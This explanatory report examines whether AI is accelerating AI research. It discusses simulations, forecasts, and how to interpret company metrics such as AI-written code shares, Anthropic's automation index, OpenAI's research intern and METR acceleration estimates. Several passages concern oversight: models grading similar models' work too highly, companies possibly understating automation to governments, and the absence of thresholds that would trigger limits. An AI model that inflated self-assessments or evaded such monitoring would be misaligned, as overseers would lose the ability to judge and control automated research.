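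Forethought included retraining time in a second version of its simulation. Each time the pace of progress doubles, training has to take half as long, which uses up one doubling of software. Forethought roughly estimates that in a typical explosion the pace doubles once for every five doublings of software without retraining, and once for every six with it. The chance of at least three years of progress in one year hardly changes, and the chance of at least ten stays just under 20%. One reason is that a company can let its training runs get longer again as progress slows, which softens the slowdown.

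This result depends on training runs getting ever shorter. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the time needed to go once round the feedback loop, which he calls the generation time, shrinks rapidly towards zero. Progress would probably stop accelerating so steeply once developers could no longer shorten the generation time.

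Growth can be very fast even if the time per generation is fixed. Suppose every generation takes three months, and the first doubles efficiency, the second quadruples it, the third raises it eightfold and the fourth sixteenfold. Efficiency then rises 1,024-fold in a year (2 × 4 × 8 × 16), even though retraining never gets faster. A three-month training run therefore rules out an explosion over a weekend but not one over a year or two. The pace depends on how much better each new model is, and the AI researchers have to design it using only the abilities of the current one.

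Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could instead keep improving the same model through post-training, but say it is unclear how far this can go. Fine-tuning and new scaffolds are quick, but large RL runs are slow, and long tasks add waiting time that more chips can't remove. Leaving the base model unchanged also creates the conditions for a growth spurt. Small updates can probably avoid the wait through post-training, but a long explosion would still need new base models or another way to get the same gains.

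### What forecasters expect

The *Takeoff Forecast* behind AI 2027, a widely read 2025 scenario, lists milestones in AI research ability. It estimates how long people alone would need to improve the software enough to reach each milestone, then divides that time by how much faster AI makes the research. If a milestone would take people ten years and AI makes research 20 times as fast, reaching it takes six months. This method avoids estimating r, but it requires a guess about how long people would take to build systems that nobody has built. Forethought calculates that its own model gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the median AI 2027 scenario.

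The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, still expects the intelligence explosion to start early. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists the group's November 2026 update under the title "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

Chan and colleagues give no overall probability. The 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Davidson. They calculate that if AI did all the research and r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. This assumes that no other bottleneck appears. They describe the evidence on compute as mixed and say there is no direct evidence on slow processes such as training runs. Their paper therefore gives more support for taking an explosion seriously than for any particular speed.

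The AI researcher Nathan Lambert is more sceptical in his Interconnects essay *State of play of AI progress*. He observes that each further task costs more to solve as scaling gets expensive, and he expects AI to become reliable at many tasks rather than so intelligent that it transforms whole fields. He also doubts that companies short of compute would give automated researchers billions of dollars' worth of it. A reader replied that the price of a given level of performance already falls 9- to 40-fold a year, so automated researchers that sped this up would save far more compute than they used. This answers the budget objection only if automated researchers do make such fast progress, which is the point in dispute.

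Surveys from before the developments of 2026 gave lower odds than Forethought. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR study from August 2025 in which the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, gave 8%. These figures include the chance that automation doesn't arrive in time, so they don't contradict Forethought's 57%, which assumes it has. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028, about twice Redwood Research's estimate for full automation. Such an AI could still improve its successors too slowly for an explosion.

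The table lists combinations of possible answers to these questions and the outcome each would produce on a fixed stock of chips. Its numbers come from the simplified calculations above, so they show rough sizes rather than predictions.

| Research done by AI | Initial speed-up and r | Other conditions | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most tasks, but not all | Any | People still do the rest | Faster progress, limited by the human tasks |
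| All | 2×, r = 0.7 | None | Overall progress slower than today's |
| All | 8×, r = 0.7 | None | About two years of progress in the first year, slowing throughout |
| All | 8×, r = 1.2 | Limits far away, training runs can get shorter | Three years of progress in well under a year, then a slowdown |
| All | 32×, r well above 1 | Limits more than ten orders of magnitude away | More than ten years of progress in one year |
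| Post-training only | r above 1 at first | Pretraining still needed and unchanged | A growth spurt that at most doubles efficiency if each uses half the compute |
| All | r above 1 for narrow capabilities | Other skills need slow real-world data | Rapid gains in code and mathematics, with other work lagging |
| All | r above 1 | Each new model takes at least three months | Possibly large jumps, but no more than four new models a year |

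## How to read the signals that companies and evaluators publish

Only AI companies can directly measure most of the quantities that determine whether a software-only explosion is under way, so outsiders have to judge from what the companies and a few evaluators publish. Most of these figures measure how much work AI does. Fewer measure what that work produces, and hardly any measure whether that work is making models improve faster, which is the evidence that bears most directly on acceleration.

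### Shares of code written by AI

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before its coding agent, Claude Code, came out in February 2025. The figure counts production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 50% of new code at Google, which Google's parent company published early in 2026. The companies may count different things, so the gap between 50% and 80% doesn't show how much they differ in their use of AI to write code.

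These figures measure activity rather than output. Anthropic reports that GitHub, the site that stores most of the world's software, recorded about 1 billion saved changes to code in 2025 and was on pace for about 14 billion a year by mid-2026. The amount of useful software surely didn't grow 14-fold. Anthropic also says that the eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

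Useful output doesn't always advance AI. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years for the same work. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that wouldn't otherwise have happened, so the fixes didn't save four years of research, and they may not have helped develop the next model.

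Even if AI wrote 100% of a company's code, that would be weak evidence of faster research. If writing code takes a quarter of a researcher's time and AI does it instantly, research becomes at most 1.33 times as fast (1/0.75). Anthropic also says that human code review has become a bottleneck. A sharp fall in the time from an idea to a tested result would be stronger evidence than a further rise in AI's share of the code.

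### The share of research that Claude "leads"

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the automation of research more directly. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works fully on its own). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

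Steady improvement could produce this jump, even though it looks like acceleration. Suppose the difficulty of research tasks follows a bell curve, and Claude can lead every task below a difficulty level that rises by the same amount each month. If the share of tasks it can lead rises from 1% to 26% in six months, it reaches 85% after another six and nearly 100% after six more. The share rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, although Claude improves at a constant pace. A rise to 85% by early 2027 would not by itself show that progress had accelerated.

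The effect on speed may also be modest so far. If the 26% would otherwise have taken 26% of staff time, and now takes none, staff can do at most 1.35 times as much (1/0.74), before counting AI's help with the other tasks. Later gains raise this limit far more than early ones, and going from 90% to 95% doubles it from 10 to 20 times. Chan and colleagues warn that automating the last task that depends on people could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics.

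Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and acknowledged that it used its own models to rate the work. A model may rate work by similar models too highly. Written records may also favour agents, which log every step, over a researcher who thinks for a day and writes one message. A constant bias would distort the index's level more than its trend, but a new rating model could change the bias.

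Anthropic's figures on coding sessions have the same weakness. Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier, but a copy of Claude decided which sessions had succeeded. Both figures would be much more convincing if outside researchers rated a random sample of the same work and got similar results. Anthropic's count of its agents is less useful. About 30,000 were working at any one time on its main internal platform in August, but the count doesn't measure how many of them found anything worth keeping.

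### OpenAI's research intern and its spending on agents

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

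How much this matters depends on how long the interventions take. An agent that needs half an hour of human help on an eight-hour task still saves most of the time, but one that needs six hours of help saves little. OpenAI defined the milestone and judged for itself that it had reached it, so the claim is evidence of automation rather than of acceleration. A better sign would be a steady fall, from one model to the next, in the human time needed for tasks of a fixed length. OpenAI has begun to publish some of the metrics needed to track this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) lists success rates and interventions by task length among its reported metrics, along with the speed of experiments and the productivity of contributors.

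OpenAI also reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so this one must have started at 1% or less. It could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.2% to 20%, and which of these happened matters more than the growth rate.

Cunningham and colleagues use this kind of share to estimate how strongly research responds to better models. At the top of their range, an ECI point is worth 30% more inference compute. If compute also makes up all research spending, a share of 1% gives a response of 0.3% per point and a share of 20% gives 6%, both well below the 15% needed for self-sustaining acceleration. OpenAI could therefore make its figure more useful by publishing the current share. Chan and colleagues also suggest comparing internal use with customer use, to separate automation from the company's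 growth.

### What staff report and what trials find

The fourfold productivity gain reported at Anthropic comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams. Anthropic asked how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. This wording excludes the extra, less valuable work that AI makes possible, which makes it a better measure than counting code. Anthropic still expects that the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have considered their own biases.

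METR is more critical of an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic cited in its February 2026 risk report. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, questions and framing, and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI automated all of it. Like that survey, METR's own survey of technical workers relies on self-assessment.

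Changes in self-reported gains over time are also hard to interpret. Chan and colleagues point out that people may overestimate a new tool at first, then underestimate it once they are used to it and expect more. Researchers may also stop counting a task as part of their job after AI takes it over, so the time saved no longer shows up in the survey.

Randomized trials avoid this problem by measuring how long people take with and without AI. METR's 2025 trial found that AI slowed down experienced open-source developers. This result is a good reason to distrust impressions, but the trial tested early-2025 tools on ordinary software development, so it is weak evidence about AI research in late 2026.

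Cunningham and colleagues would like a trial to measure how much extra capability adds to productivity. A company could give some researchers Claude Opus 4.7 and others Opus 4.8, which scores one ECI point higher. But if the time per task has a standard deviation of 1 log point, the company would need about 800 tasks with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15% difference. To tell a 15% gain from a 9% gain, it would need about 5,500. Comparing models five points apart would be easier. Over five points, a gain of 15% per point compounds to 2.0 times and a gain of 9% to 1.5 times, and about 220 tasks with each model could distinguish the two. Such a trial would still measure only people's productivity, while the threshold concerns all research effort, including experiments.

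### Trends in capability

Capability scores measure the models themselves, so they avoid the question of whether AI's work was useful. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts growth in the best ECI score at about 15 points a year after April 2024, and its September 2026 update puts it at 14 points a year since September 2024. Scores rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a pace of about 16 points a year.

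A record score shows progress, but progress is accelerating only if the score rises faster than before, and it has risen by a nearly constant 14 to 16 points a year. If software supplies half of all progress and AI had doubled the pace of software progress throughout that last year, the score should have risen by about 22 points. The public trend is therefore evidence against a boost that large, unless compute growth slowed at the same time. A recent boost might not be visible yet, since a new method can take months to reach a released model.

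The ECI trend also fits different rates of software progress. If ECI rises 6.5 points for each e-fold increase in compute, a rise of 15 points a year requires effective compute to grow about tenfold a year (e^(15/6.5)). If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, software needed to become about 2.2 times as efficient each year. If the best models used hardly any more training compute than their predecessors, software progress was close to tenfold a year. Outsiders can't tell which is right without knowing how much compute went into recent models.

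By contrast, METR's time horizon has started to grow faster. Anthropic puts the doubling time at roughly four months, down from seven. But the faster trend goes back to 2024, when AI agents did little research, so their work can't explain most of the change. The time horizon is also becoming less useful for spotting a new acceleration, because METR found that Mythos Preview could manage tasks of at least 16 hours, which is near the limit of what METR can measure without new tasks.

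Companies can use private tests to follow progress beyond such limits. Anthropic has its own version of Epoch AI's index, with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones, so combining the two series could show an acceleration that never happened or hide a real one.

### Acceleration that AI caused

The most direct evidence would show both that progress had sped up and that AI was the reason. Anthropic has reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI. In the autumn of 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast as before and that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. These findings don't necessarily conflict. If "almost twice" means 1.9 times, AI's share of the extra speed would bring the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, which is less than the twofold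 acceleration Anthropic was describing.

METR's estimate also does not necessarily conflict with the steady ECI trend, because METR examined one company's models, while the trend follows the best public score from any company.

The choice of baseline can matter as much as the measurement. Chan and colleagues quote a threshold from Anthropic's safety policy, which is met when AI compresses two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one. METR's baseline starts only in March 2024, about when leading models began to improve roughly twice as fast. Progress could therefore look twice as fast as in the years before 2024 even if AI systems contributed little to the research.

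Attributing progress to AI is harder still, because nobody can observe how fast the same company would have progressed without it. Evidence from several periods would help. If progress ran at 1, 1.6, 1.6 and 1.6 times its old pace, AI probably gave research a one-time boost. If it ran at 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2 times that pace while chips and staff kept growing at the same rate, the feedback would probably be getting stronger. To show that the acceleration could sustain itself, the company would still have to subtract the effect of the added chips and staff.

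### What outsiders can see and what they need

Outsiders can track chip sales, the prices developers charge and benchmark scores. They can also estimate staff numbers from sites such as LinkedIn, and in some cases total compute spending from company accounts. Outsiders can't see how much compute companies use for RL, what they spend on environments, or how they divide research compute between experiments and agents. Many leading companies stopped disclosing even pretraining compute in 2024, as Chan and colleagues note, though European law requires some disclosure.

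The information that companies and evaluators publish can show that models are getting better and cheaper without showing why. A price cut, for example, may come from better software, newer chips or a smaller profit margin.

Two METR researchers who worked on the Cunningham paper say in a note about it that companies have released a lot of useful data in 2026 but could release much more. The table lists some of the most useful requests for data.

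| Data | Requested by | What it would help to establish | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024, including post-training | Cunningham and colleagues | How fast software is improving | Competitors could learn from it |
| Compute used for training, experiments, internal agents and customers | Both groups | How much research AI does and whether experiments limit it | Companies may classify the same work differently |
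| Compute as a share of research spending | Chan and colleagues | Whether machines are taking over work from people | Larger training runs also raise the share |
| Researchers' time by activity | Chan and colleagues | Whether people have moved from doing research to checking it | Privacy, and thinking leaves no record on a screen |
| Trials measuring the benefit of extra capability | Cunningham and colleagues | How much research responds to better models | Small differences need many tasks |
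| Results on real training problems for agents, people and mixed teams, by budget | Cunningham and colleagues | Whether agents' gains run out as spending grows | Human comparisons are expensive |
| Spending on training data | Cunningham and colleagues | How much progress depends on data | Suppliers' figures would give only part of the total |

Companies probably have much of this data already. Mint reports that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development during one week in July 2026 went to safety work. For AI-driven research, the share was about 12%. Anthropic must have sorted its compute by purpose to calculate those shares, so it could probably also publish how much goes to experiments and how much to agents.

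For figures too sensitive to publish, Chan and colleagues recommend confidential reporting to governments, possibly as industry-wide totals. They also want third parties to check the numbers, because a company that fears government intervention could understate how much it has automated. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own staff. Raj adds in *AI is now building AI* that these evaluators will monitor key metrics.

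Even with better data, companies would still have to decide how to respond. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* observes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a threshold for any of these metrics that would trigger limits on automation. Many of the metrics also lag behind events, as Chan and colleagues warn, so there may be much less time to act once the numbers look worrying.
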